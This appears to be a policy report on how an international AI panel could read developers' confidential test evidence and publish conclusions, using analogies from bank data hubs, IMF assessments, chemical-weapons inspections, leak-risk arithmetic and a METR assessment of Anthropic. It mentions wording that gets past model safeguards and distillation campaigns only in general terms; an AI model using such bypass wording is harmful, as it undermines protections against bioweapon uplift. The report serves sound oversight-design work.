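| Special reports with combined figures | Designated staff at selected international institutions | Approval from all the home authorities |

Nobody outside these bodies can obtain the data, according to the BIS.

Authorities from all 11 jurisdictions have signed the multilateral memorandum that governs the hub. Before joining, they assessed each other's confidentiality rules. A governance group oversees the sharing. Oung reported that each jurisdiction had one vote, decisions had to be unanimous and sharing was reciprocal. Any member can therefore block a change, and a country with no data to contribute would have little claim to receive any.

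### Colleges, memoranda and IMF assessments

Financial authorities also share confidential information in other ways. A supervisory college brings together the authorities that oversee one international bank, and the home supervisor usually chairs it. A bilateral memorandum sets out how two authorities will cooperate. Regulators use the 2002 multilateral memorandum of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) mainly to investigate offences such as insider trading. In the IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program, a visiting team examines a country's whole financial system.

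| Arrangement | Legal basis | Rule on passing information on | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory college | National law and memoranda. EU law requires colleges for many cross-border banks | The authority that supplied the information must normally agree | Normally nothing about the bank |
| Bilateral memorandum | National laws that permit sharing. The memorandum itself is usually not binding | The supplier must normally agree, unless a law compels disclosure | Often the memorandum, but not the information |
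| IOSCO memorandum | National laws. The memorandum is not binding | Regulators may use information for listed purposes, such as enforcement, and need consent for others | The memorandum and its signatories. Some evidence may emerge in enforcement cases |
| IMF assessment | The IMF's founding treaty and decisions of its board | Data on individual banks stays within the team | A report on financial stability, if the country agrees to publish it |

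The consent rules in the first two rows are forms of originator control. If AI authorities copied them, a British official who learned about an American model through a supervisory college would need American consent before telling a panel.

A regulator can sign IOSCO's memorandum only after showing that its national law lets it obtain records and share them with foreign regulators. An AI agreement could likewise require each government to show that it can obtain developers' test files and protect foreign secrets. Regulators that have signed IOSCO's memorandum may still refuse a request on grounds of public or national interest.

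In the late 1980s, supervisors formed a college for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, whose complicated structure left no single authority in charge of the whole bank. The college failed to stop a huge fraud, which continued until regulators closed the bank in July 1991. A college combines what its members know, but it is much less useful against a company that deceives all of them. An AI hub would have the same weakness if a developer gave every authority an incomplete test file.

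The IMF's assessments are the closest match to what an AI panel would do, because outsiders read confidential evidence and write their own report. The *Confidentiality Protocol*, which the IMF and World Bank wrote in 2000, sets three levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, staff lock documents away, log them and show them only to people with a specific need to know. Outside consultants must agree to keep information secret even after their contracts end. The team consults the country being assessed about each consultant and takes security concerns into account, but the protocol does not give the country an explicit veto.

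The team must also try to agree with the information's supplier on when to relax the restrictions. An AI panel could use a similar rule to relax secrecy sooner for training methods than for hazardous information.

The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, a guide to the assessments, explains that an assessment team does not share data on individual banks even with the IMF's board. When the team publishes test results, it uses labels such as "Bank A" or gives combined figures. National authorities can comment on supporting documents, but they do not receive the main stability report for comment before the board does, and they can then ask only for factual corrections. This gives the team more independence than METR had in its early 2026 pilot, when developers saw the draft before publication.

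But the country decides whether to publish the report. In *Bilateral Surveillance*, part of a 2019 evaluation, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) found that countries had published two-thirds of the stability reports completed since 2010. The rate was 85% for the 29 most important financial sectors and 55% for the rest.

In 2010 the IMF's board made regular assessments compulsory for jurisdictions with the most important financial sectors, and the list had grown to 47 by 2021. But the IMF's founding treaty still allows members to withhold information so detailed that it would disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported that IMF staff considered lack of access to supervisory data an important obstacle, while national authorities cited legal and practical limits on sharing it.

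According to the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review*, virtually all national authorities now share confidential data with its teams for stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a severe shock. When a team may not see certain data, it sometimes shares computer code with national officials who can. OpenMined's remote queries work on much the same principle.

Access doesn't guarantee a useful report. Private analysts told the IEO that the reports were too infrequent and too guarded to reveal much about changing market risks. Some officials thought the IMF already received more data than it had time to analyse. An assessment typically takes 18 to 24 months from first contact to the board's discussion, and many authorities said findings on financial stability could become outdated in that time. An AI panel that worked at this speed might report on a model after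 its developer had replaced it.

### Has the hub worked?

The best evidence for the hub comes from before its launch. Hsu said that when fears of a Greek default spread in 2011, the senior supervisors' reports were the only way authorities could see the whole financial system's exposures to troubled governments and banks. He had helped create the original table and was speaking at an anniversary celebration, so he is not a neutral source. Outsiders cannot easily check how often the hub's reports have changed a decision, because the reports are secret.

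Better data also may not lead to better judgment. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, organised the hub's creation. The FSB (2013) noted that before the crisis there was little consistent information on the links between large international banks. The crisis also revealed serious deficiencies in the IMF's data, but the IEO concluded that data shortfalls were not central to the IMF's failures of surveillance.

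The hub took much longer to build than its planners expected:

| Data | Expected start, as of June 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Credit exposures | Already under way | Collection began in March 2013 |
| Funding sources | Around mid-2014 | The stage began in June 2015 |
| Detailed balance sheets | Around late 2015 | Banks in all participating jurisdictions had started reporting by 2021 |

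The start dates for the first two stages come from the IMF and FSB's *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2015), and the last entry comes from their 2021 report of the same title. The first stage began four and a half years after Lehman collapsed, even though it largely pooled data that supervisors already had. The third stage required banks in many countries to classify everything they owned and owed in the same way, and some had to adapt old computer systems.

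International bodies also waited years for information from the hub. In 2009 the G20 asked the FSB to consult the IMF on what data to collect. But when the hub opened, only national supervisors could see its reports. In *Potential use of G-SIB I-I and I-A data for policy*, Rahmouni-Rousseau (2014) of the FSB's secretariat described a trade-off between keeping the data confidential and making full use of it. To ease it, she suggested combining figures, removing names and giving the hub's own staff more capacity for analysis.

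In March 2015, after a legal review, the FSB's members agreed to broaden access to the hub's data through special reports for the BIS, the FSB and the IMF. Tissot and Bese Goksu wrote in 2017 that the parties were still settling the practical details, and in 2021 the IMF still listed the hub's data among the information to which it had limited access. Hsu reported that all three bodies were receiving combined reports by October 2023. The process was slow even though the IMF had helped to design the data collection and most of the governments involved wanted it to succeed. An AI panel that relied on a similar hub should expect a long wait and might never see a developer's name.

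The first lesson Tissot and Bese Goksu drew from the hub was that political support is important. The hub's support came from an explicit request by the G20. Such support can fade. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found a worrying trend of delayed or stalled financial reforms, with continuing gaps in sharing data on some short-term lending. The FSB's decisions are not binding, so it cannot order governments to complete the reforms.

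### An AI version of the hub

For the question about novices and biological weapons, an AI hub could work like this:

1. Each developer fills in a standard form for its home authority. The form gives the version of the model, the safeguards in place, the number of participants, and the success rates with and without the model.
2. The authority checks the form against the developer's test file and sends it to a neutral hub through a legal gateway.
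3. The hub checks whether the tests are comparable and gives the participating authorities a report that names the models.
4. The panel receives a version without names and can ask the hub for further analysis.
5. The panel publishes its conclusions, under rules that prevent totals from revealing one company's result.

The transcripts would stay with the developer and its home authority, so the hub would hold little hazardous information. Its host would still need strong legal protection. The BIS, for example, has an agreement with Switzerland that shields its archives from seizure. A new AI body would have to negotiate a similar agreement or find a host that already has one.

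Such a hub would be most useful for risks that several developers share. For example, if the same trick bypassed the safeguards of models from four companies in three countries, each authority might think the problem was local. The hub could show that the problem was widespread, as the supervisors' table showed how many banks relied on the same insurers.

Pooling companies' results would add less to the question about novices. Exposures add up across banks, but a would-be attacker can choose the most helpful model. Suppose five models raise novices' success rates by 2, 2, 3, 3 and 30 percentage points. The average of 8 hides the dangerous model. A panel would need the highest figure and the details of that test, and combined reports may omit both. For this question, letting two biologists read one developer's file could be more useful than pooling results from every company.

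### Where the analogy breaks down

A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can demand data, impose penalties and ultimately withdraw that licence. Most AI authorities outside the EU have no such powers, so the hub might receive mostly reassuring results.

Developers' data is also less standardised than bank data. A $4 billion loan means much the same in London and Tokyo, and banks had reported to supervisors for decades before the hub opened. Joint exercises by safety institutes showed that their scores are not yet comparable. Banks did not start reporting balance sheets in a common format until 2021, so a broad template for AI risks would probably take too long. The hub's first stage is a better model because it covered a narrow set of figures that supervisors already collected.

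AI also has far fewer companies and home countries than banking, so removing names protects developers less than it protects banks. The reciprocity rule would exclude most UN members, because they have no frontier developer and so no test files to contribute. A panel made up of people from those countries could still receive reports, but under the bank hub's rules it would be treated like the IMF, which receives combined figures, and only when every home authority agrees.

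The most serious difference between sharing bank data and sharing AI data is the rivalry between the United States and China. The bank hub can work without some banks because it covers more than 80% of the globally important ones. By the UN panel's count of notable AI models in 2025, an AI hub without China would miss about a third of them, and one without the United States would miss more than half. That count includes many models that are not at the frontier, and the two countries' share of frontier models is probably even higher.

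If both countries joined under a unanimity rule, either could block a report to the panel. Majority voting would remove the veto but make both countries less likely to join. A compromise would be to require each government's consent when it submits a form, before anyone has compared the results.

The American and Chinese governments have some reason to cooperate. Bank supervisors share bad news because a bank that fails in New York can cause losses in London within days. A pandemic would also cross borders, so both governments benefit from knowing whether any model makes one easier to start. They have much less reason to share results on hacking or on AI that speeds up AI research, because a company's secrets in those areas may also be a national advantage. A first agreement could cover only biological tests.

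A panel could copy the IMF's method with one willing country while governments negotiated over a hub. A small team would read the evidence at the national safety institute, keep the developers' names confidential and write its own conclusions. The country would have to agree in advance to let the conclusions be published, which the IMF does not require, and the developers would have to allow the institute to show their files to the team.

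## What could leak, and how could the risk be reduced?

Even a small team reading developers' files at a national safety institute would learn information that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want. The damage from a leak would depend on what the team had seen.

### Four kinds of loss

| What leaks | Who would gain most | How long the harm lasts | Does the question about novices require it? |
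|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A company or government that wants the model without its training costs or safeguards | Until better models are widely available | No |
| Training methods | A competing developer | Until competitors work the methods out for themselves | Only in part, to learn how much biology the training data contained |
| Hazardous findings | Anyone who wants to cause mass harm | Indefinitely | Yes |
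| Knowledge of a developer's weaknesses | Attackers who want to get past its safeguards or into its computers | Until the developer fixes them | Yes, for weaknesses in the safeguards |

A developer's file of tests on whether its model could help novices make biological weapons would mainly contain hazardous findings and evidence of weak safeguards. A single transcript might show both a corrected laboratory step and the wording that got the model to supply it. The developer could withhold the weights and most of its training methods, the information competitors would pay most for, which should make access easier to negotiate.

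Weights have leaked through research access before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. A panel that only read documents in a data room would have no copy of the model to leak.

### RUSI's framework

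In May 2026 the think tank RUSI published a framework by Hurel and colleagues that relates kinds of access to kinds of harm. They developed it with support from Google and input from 39 experts, gathered through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and separate consultations. It covers closed models and outside evaluators, such as testing companies and independent researchers. They did not study government regulators or international panels, so the framework applies to a panel only by analogy.

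The framework has seven risk categories, plus weaponisation as a possible outcome. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, medium means it clearly helps, and low means it contributes little. The table shows the five kinds of access most relevant to a panel. It leaves out system settings, connected tools and the computers that run the model. A dash means "not applicable".

| Risk | Test data and results | Training data | Putting questions to the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
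|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone gets a working copy | – | – | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough to build a similar model | Medium | High | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation: someone secretly alters the model | Low | Medium | – | – | High |
| Safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards | Medium | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure: a mistake reveals sensitive material | High | High | Low | High | Medium |
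| Credential compromise: someone steals a login | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence: access continues after it should have ended | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Weaponisation: someone uses the model's abilities to cause harm | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

If a panel reads test results but has no access to the model, model theft is no longer a risk and the main danger is accidental exposure, which can result from a very ordinary mistake. For example, Hurel and colleagues cite a press report that a contractor had left a folder open online with guidance on which websites to use when training Anthropic's models. The report found no evidence that anyone had misused it.

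The low rating for weaponisation through test results looks wrong for the question about novices, because a transcript with corrected laboratory instructions could help anyone who read it. But Hurel and colleagues were rating test results in general, and they describe all the ratings as indicative and open to change. The dashes for access persistence are also puzzling because, according to the accompanying text, persistence amplifies threats across every kind of access. For example, a forgotten login to a folder of transcripts would certainly matter.

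The framework's controls are technical, procedural or contractual. Technical controls include secure enclaves, hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically. Procedural controls include security training, reviews of activity logs and checklists for ending access. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches promptly. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical controls, and make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for nearly all the others.

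An international panel might struggle to meet its share of the joint controls, which include a security assessment that evaluators must pass before they get access. The UN panel's members work for many different universities and other employers. If they read files on their own computers, the developer would have to trust every employer's network.

### Who would want the panel's secrets?

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. CyberScoop reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, and China rejected the accusations, according to the Associated Press (2026). The agencies also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate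 research technique (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*).

The accusers have a stake in this rivalry, but developers have published their own figures. Just Security reports Anthropic's claim that three of the companies used ordinary customer access, through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If a panel could send a model 5,000 questions, that would be about one three-thousandth as many exchanges. A panel's questions would therefore be a poor way to copy a model, unless the panel also saw things that customers don't, such as the model's full reasoning.

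Insiders can also leak secrets. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google software engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Prosecutors added charges of economic espionage in 2025. The material allegedly concerned the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. Developers already trust many employees with secrets like these, so a few outside readers who see only test results would add little to the total risk.

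These cases show that companies, and perhaps governments, want American AI secrets, but not that a particular Chinese scientist would steal one. Nationality is a poor test of trustworthiness because it excludes careful people and admits any citizen of the approved country, even one with large debts or a grudge. RUSI's commentary on the American order of June 2026 against foreign users of two Anthropic models accepts that there are reasonable arguments for different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have.

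Multinational membership adds some risks. More governments have a citizen on the panel whom they could pressure through a job, a relative or the law. Members also travel more and work under different security rules. But some of this pressure can come from a government other than the member's own, so it would be better to apply the same checks to everyone: who pays them, which laws could compel them to talk, how secure their equipment is and how much they need to see.

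Mixed membership also has an advantage, because an American and a Chinese biologist who read the same file together each have a reason to watch for the other copying something or leaving out a finding.

### Spying through the UN's inspectors in Iraq

The best-known case of espionage through an international inspectorate involved a government that was helping the inspectors. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles after the 1991 Gulf War. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

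The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story, saying that at UNSCOM's request it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept other material. The officials blamed Iraq for this, because the same services guarded both the illicit weapons and the regime.

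A second operation, which the Washington Post reported in March 1999, was harder to defend. In 1996, American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. They had allegedly hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up Iraqi military communications. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* points out that this operation took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with its mandate. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly. The UN Secretary-General and UNSCOM's then-current and former heads denied knowing about it.

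Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, so the reports did not cause the breakdown. But Arms Control Today wrote that the earlier revelations might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. At the end of March a UN review panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN.

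An AI panel could have a similar problem if a friendly government supplied its secure computers or lent it staff. The government might use them to collect information about foreign developers, and other countries might suspect this even if it didn't. The panel could buy its own equipment, let specialists from rival countries inspect it, and pay its own technical staff. If it still needed a government's help, the two should agree in writing on what the government may keep.

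### How chemical-weapons inspectors protect secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty banning chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, where companies worry about trade secrets. Such worries can stop an agreement. The separate treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectorate. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying compliance with that treaty because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

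Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record irrelevant things they happen to see. Staff share confidential information only with colleagues who need it, and as far as possible they store it in a form that does not identify the plant. Some sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. Secrecy agreements cover a person's employment and the five years after it. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, and a frontier developer would probably refuse such a term from a panel.

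The OPCW's (2017) confidentiality policy forbids countries from using it to conceal a violation, and Apollo Research's terms similarly ban deleting unfavourable findings.

The treaty also has detailed rules for "managed access", which lets inspectors investigate a suspicion while the inspected country protects unrelated secrets. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists several methods, and most have a close equivalent for an AI test file:

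| At an inspected site | In a data room |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers | Black out details of training methods |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals and what they break down into | Run an agreed program that returns only a score |
| Let inspectors choose a share of the buildings at random | Let the biologists choose a share of the transcripts at random |
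| In exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to an area | Let only one biologist read the most dangerous transcripts |

Random choice protects most of the material, but the panel may miss something important. Suppose a file has 500 transcripts, and in 10 of them the model gives a novice decisive help. If the biologists read 50 at random, the chance that they see none of the 10 is:

(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (441/491) ≈ 35%

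They could be fairly sure that such help was not common, but they could easily miss it if it was rare.

A country that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, for example by partly uncovering a piece of equipment. The same duty would be valuable in an AI agreement. A developer that withheld a transcript might have to let a biologist question the scientist who graded it, or to repeat the test on a harmless organism.

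The managed-access rules apply to "challenge inspections", which one country requests when it suspects another of cheating. No country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how well the rules work under pressure. There is more experience with routine nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the agency as reporting no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970. This is encouraging, but it is the agency's own account, and it would not include spying that went undetected.

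### A leak over a scientific dispute

The OPCW's rules did not prevent a serious breach. In 2018 the OPCW investigated an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An inspector who had played a minor supporting role wrote his own assessment of two gas cylinders from the site. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), he gave university professors a USB drive containing material with the highest secrecy classification, after the team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. The assessment appeared on a website in May 2019.

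The inquiry found that a second inspector continued to discuss confidential material with the organisation's staff after leaving. Both inspectors had signed secrecy agreements. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website.

The OPCW was investigating two people who disputed its findings, and neither cooperated with the inquiry. In a document circulated at the United Nations (2020), a former inspector said he was not a whistleblower and wanted science and engineering to settle the dispute about Douma.

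Whoever was right about the cylinders, the inspectors seem to have wanted to correct a finding, not to sell a secret, so checks on their finances or foreign contacts would probably not have revealed the risk. An AI panel could face the same risk if one of its biologists believed that the others were hiding or exaggerating a danger. To give a dissenting reader an alternative to leaking, the panel could let them leave a sealed note in the data room and require an independent scientist with access to the same file to answer it.

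### How many people should have access?

Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance each year of causing a leak, whether through theft, carelessness or a stolen password. The figure is only an illustration. Each person then has a 99% chance of not causing one. If the risks are independent, meaning that one person's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people in a year is:

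1 − 0.99ⁿ

| People with access | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over a three-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 70% |
| 6 | 6% | 17% |

This is a strong argument for letting a few people read the evidence instead of the whole panel. But the risks may not be independent. If everyone's notes are on the same server, one break-in exposes them all, and having fewer readers would not make the server any safer. A 5% yearly chance of a break-in would raise the total risk of a leak from about 6% to 11% with six readers, and from 33% to 36% with all 40 members.

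People can also influence one another. In the Douma case, the second inspector knew about the first one's assessment before it appeared online. A government might also pressure several members at once. When risks are linked like this, leaks tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the yearly chance of a leak is 1% for a group of any size, but a leak would expose everything that any member knew. The formula can therefore overstate the chance of a leak, and it doesn't measure how much harm one could do.

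The 1% may depend on the size of the group. Someone in a group of 40 has less reason to fear being caught leaking than someone in a group of six, and may be less careful with a file that others also have. The risk also depends on what members see, since 40 people with a one-page summary could do less harm than six with all the transcripts.

### What each safeguard would hide from the panel

Every safeguard against theft also keeps some information from the panel. The table lists what the panel would give up.

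| Safeguard | Losses it mainly reduces | What the panel might not learn |
|---|---|---|
| No access to weights | Model weights | Whether the model's internal states contain dangerous knowledge that its answers leave out |
| Divided material, with no reader seeing everything | Training methods and hazardous findings | How evidence in one part of the file explains a result in another |
| Time limits | Hazardous findings and knowledge of weaknesses | Whether a surprising result holds up after further tests or an update |
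| Logged and limited queries | Copying of the model, and knowledge of weaknesses | Rare failures, and the answers to questions that members would not ask while the developer could watch |
| A subgroup of readers | Hazardous findings | Whether the other members would have judged the evidence differently |

For the question about novices, the panel would lose least by giving up access to the weights. The developer could still let an outside evaluator examine the model's internal states and add the results to the file.

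It would be better to divide the material by subject than by steps in the laboratory procedure. A biologist could read the complete instructions for the procedure without the wording that got past the safeguards, a security specialist could examine that wording without the instructions, and a statistician could work from the scores alone. Giving each biologist only a few steps would prevent anyone from leaving with the whole procedure, but the panel wants to know whether the model can guide a novice through all of it, and nobody could judge that from a fragment.

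Some questions can be answered with much less detail. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving inspectors enough access to confirm that a data centre is not running a forbidden training run, but not enough to see exactly what its computers are doing. This could work for a limit on computing power, but not for biological instructions, because the details are what make them dangerous.

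Time limits keep forgotten accounts from staying open, but a reader who finds something unexpected on the last day needs more time. An agreement could end everyone's access after two weeks and let readers return to the same file if they give a reason. The developer would have to keep the file so that readers would not need to keep copies.

A limit on queries can hide rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts, a panel that asks 200 questions has an 82% chance of missing it, while one that asks 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. Even 5,000 questions would be tiny compared with the millions of exchanges in the distillation campaigns, so a developer would have little reason to insist on 200. Panel members would be freer to ask what they want if a neutral custodian kept the logs.

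No safeguard in the table would protect the panel's main conclusion after publication. If the panel reports that a named model gives novices substantial help, it warns governments about that model but also shows would-be attackers which one to try.

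## How can a panel publish conclusions without publishing the evidence?

A panel that has read a developer's test file can publish useful conclusions while leaving the transcripts in the data room. Deciding how much to disclose is hard because readers can combine a published number with what they already know and work out a secret. The table shows six methods, applied to the question of whether unreleased models would help novices make biological weapons.

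| Method | What the panel might publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation: combining several developers' figures | Five models raised novices' success rates by 8 percentage points on average | The average can hide one dangerous model |
| Anonymisation: leaving out names | One of the five models gave novices substantial help | Readers may guess which one |
| Ranges: giving limits instead of an exact figure | The model raised success rates by 10 to 40 points | A range wide enough to protect the figure may be too vague to act on |
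| Redaction: deleting passages | The biologists' reasoning, with the laboratory steps blacked out | The deletions can change the impression that the rest gives |
| Delayed release: publishing after an agreed date | The wording that got past the safeguards, once the developer has fixed the flaw | A warning may come too late, and some laboratory details never become safe |
| Confidential annex: restricting the evidence to a few readers | The conclusion, with a reference to the restricted evidence | Most readers cannot check it |

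### When a total gives a company away

Statistics offices have long dealt with industries in which a few companies dominate. One of their tools is the p% rule, which tests whether a total would let one company estimate another's figure too closely. A total is unsafe if:

total − largest − second largest < (p/100) × largest

Three developers might report 60, 30 and 10 safety incidents to a panel that plans to publish only the total of 100. Subtracting the two largest figures leaves 10. With p set at 20, the remainder must be at least 12 (20% of 60), so the total is unsafe to publish.

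For example, the developer with 30 incidents can subtract its own figure from the total of 100 and learn that the other two had 70 between them. The largest therefore had at most 70, only 17% above the true figure of 60. If the developer also knows from industry gossip that the smallest had about ten incidents, it can work out the largest figure almost exactly.

A fourth developer with 5 incidents would make the total safe to publish under the rule. The total would be 105 and the remainder 15, and the second-largest developer could conclude only that the largest had at most 75. The panel could instead publish a range. If it reported "between 50 and 150 incidents" for the original three, the second-largest developer would know only that the largest had no more than 120.

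Disclosing the value of p can help one developer estimate another's figure. If the second-largest developer knows that the panel uses a p of 20, it knows that the panel would have withheld the total of 105 unless the remainder was at least 20% of the largest figure. The other three developers had 75 incidents between them, so the largest had at most 75 / 1.2 = 62.5, close to its actual figure of 60. A panel could explain the rule publicly but keep its value of p secret, as statistics offices often do for this reason.

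The rule protects companies, but it does not ensure that a total is informative. The average of 8 points in the first table could come from five models that raised success rates by 2, 2, 3, 3 and 30 points. Those figures add up to 40, which leaves 7 after subtracting the two largest. Since 7 is more than 20% of 30, the total passes. The panel could safely publish the average, but governments could not tell from it that one model, the one they need to worry about, raised success rates by 30 points.

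### Why leaving out names is not enough

The panel could instead report that one of the five models gave novices substantial help, without naming it. The public would then have five candidates, but staff at each of the four safer developers could rule out their own model, leaving four. If two developers had already published convincing results from outside testers showing that their models don't give such help, the public would have only three candidates.

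The details that a panel would usually include to help readers judge the evidence can narrow the list further. For example, perhaps only one of the five developers tested a model in October, used volunteers in Singapore or planned to let customers download the model. The developers that the finding is not about also have a reason to say so publicly, which would leave the remaining one to deny it falsely or stay silent.

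Anonymity protects individual users much better than it protects developers. If a developer reports how many of its ten million users asked about growing a pathogen, nobody can pick out one user from the total. A panel could safely publish many statistics about how people use AI, but it should assume that readers will eventually identify any developer it describes in detail.

### Adding random noise

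Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit what a published result reveals about any one participant. The panel would add a random number to the true result before publishing it. The US Census Bureau used this approach to protect people's answers in the 2020 census.

A privacy parameter, written ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the protection. For any result the panel might publish, and any one developer:

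probability of the result with the developer's true answer ≤ e^ε × probability of the result with a different answer

When ε is 1, changing one developer's answer from "no" to "yes" can make any published result at most 2.7 times as likely. Readers can therefore learn only a limited amount about that developer from the result.

The panel could count how many of five models gave novices substantial help, then add a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around a sharp peak at zero. One developer's answer can change the count by at most 1, so the distribution needs a standard deviation of √2/ε. With ε at 1, that is about 1.4, which is large for a count that can only run from 0 to 5.

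The next table assumes that the true count is one and that the panel rounds the noisy result to a whole number, replacing negative results with zero. The last column is for a reader who already thought a particular developer had a 20% chance of being the dangerous one.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the published count is wrong | Chance that the panel reports zero | Highest level the reader's suspicion can reach |
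|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 78% | 39% | 29% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 61% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 22% | 11% | 83% |

With ε at 1, the panel would have a 30% chance of announcing that no model was dangerous when one was. Raising ε to 3 would make the count more accurate but give the developer of the dangerous model little privacy. No value of ε works well for a count of five companies. The same noise would hardly matter in a count of several thousand users, so differential privacy suits a panel's statistics on use but not its warnings about models.

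### Comparing one edition with the next

A panel that reports every year also has to prevent readers from working out confidential figures by comparing editions. Suppose the first edition gives a total of 105 incidents at four developers. A fifth developer joins late and reports 40 incidents for the same year, so the next edition corrects the total to 145. Both totals pass the p% rule, but anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that the new developer had exactly 40 incidents.

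Repeated releases can similarly weaken the protection that noise provides. If the panel answers the same question in three editions and adds fresh noise with ε at 1 each time, the three releases together can reveal as much as a single release with ε at 3. Repeating the first noisy answer until the underlying facts change would be safer.

Redactions can fail when two editions of a report leave out different details. One edition might give success rates of 40% with the new model and 20% without it, but omit the number of volunteers. If a later edition gave the margin of error for the difference as 16 points, a reader could calculate that each group had about 60 people. Revealing that number would do no harm, but a reader could use the same kind of reasoning to work out a training cost or a model's size.

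Before each release, someone should compare the draft with everything the panel has published and with what developers and safety institutes have published about the same models. The panel would also need a permanent list of what it has withheld and why, since its members serve for only three years and their successors might publish a figure that, combined with earlier ones, reveals withheld information.

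### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The evaluator METR faced many of these choices in its November 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could delete any non-public information from the assessment. METR is not an international panel, but its staff mostly did what a panel would do. They read records and interviewed people, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

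The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. They also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

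Readers can see part of the basis for the main estimate. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These figures are consistent with a doubling, but also with a much smaller change. METR also relied on other evidence, and Anthropic deleted most of what METR had found most informative.

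METR handled this problem well by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Without that warning, readers might have assumed that the withheld evidence was conclusive.

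The team was not unanimous, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the assessment. METR also disclosed that one member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. These disclosures help readers decide how much weight to give the conclusion without revealing any trade secrets.

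Anthropic's August risk report shows how a true statement can leave a misleading impression. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

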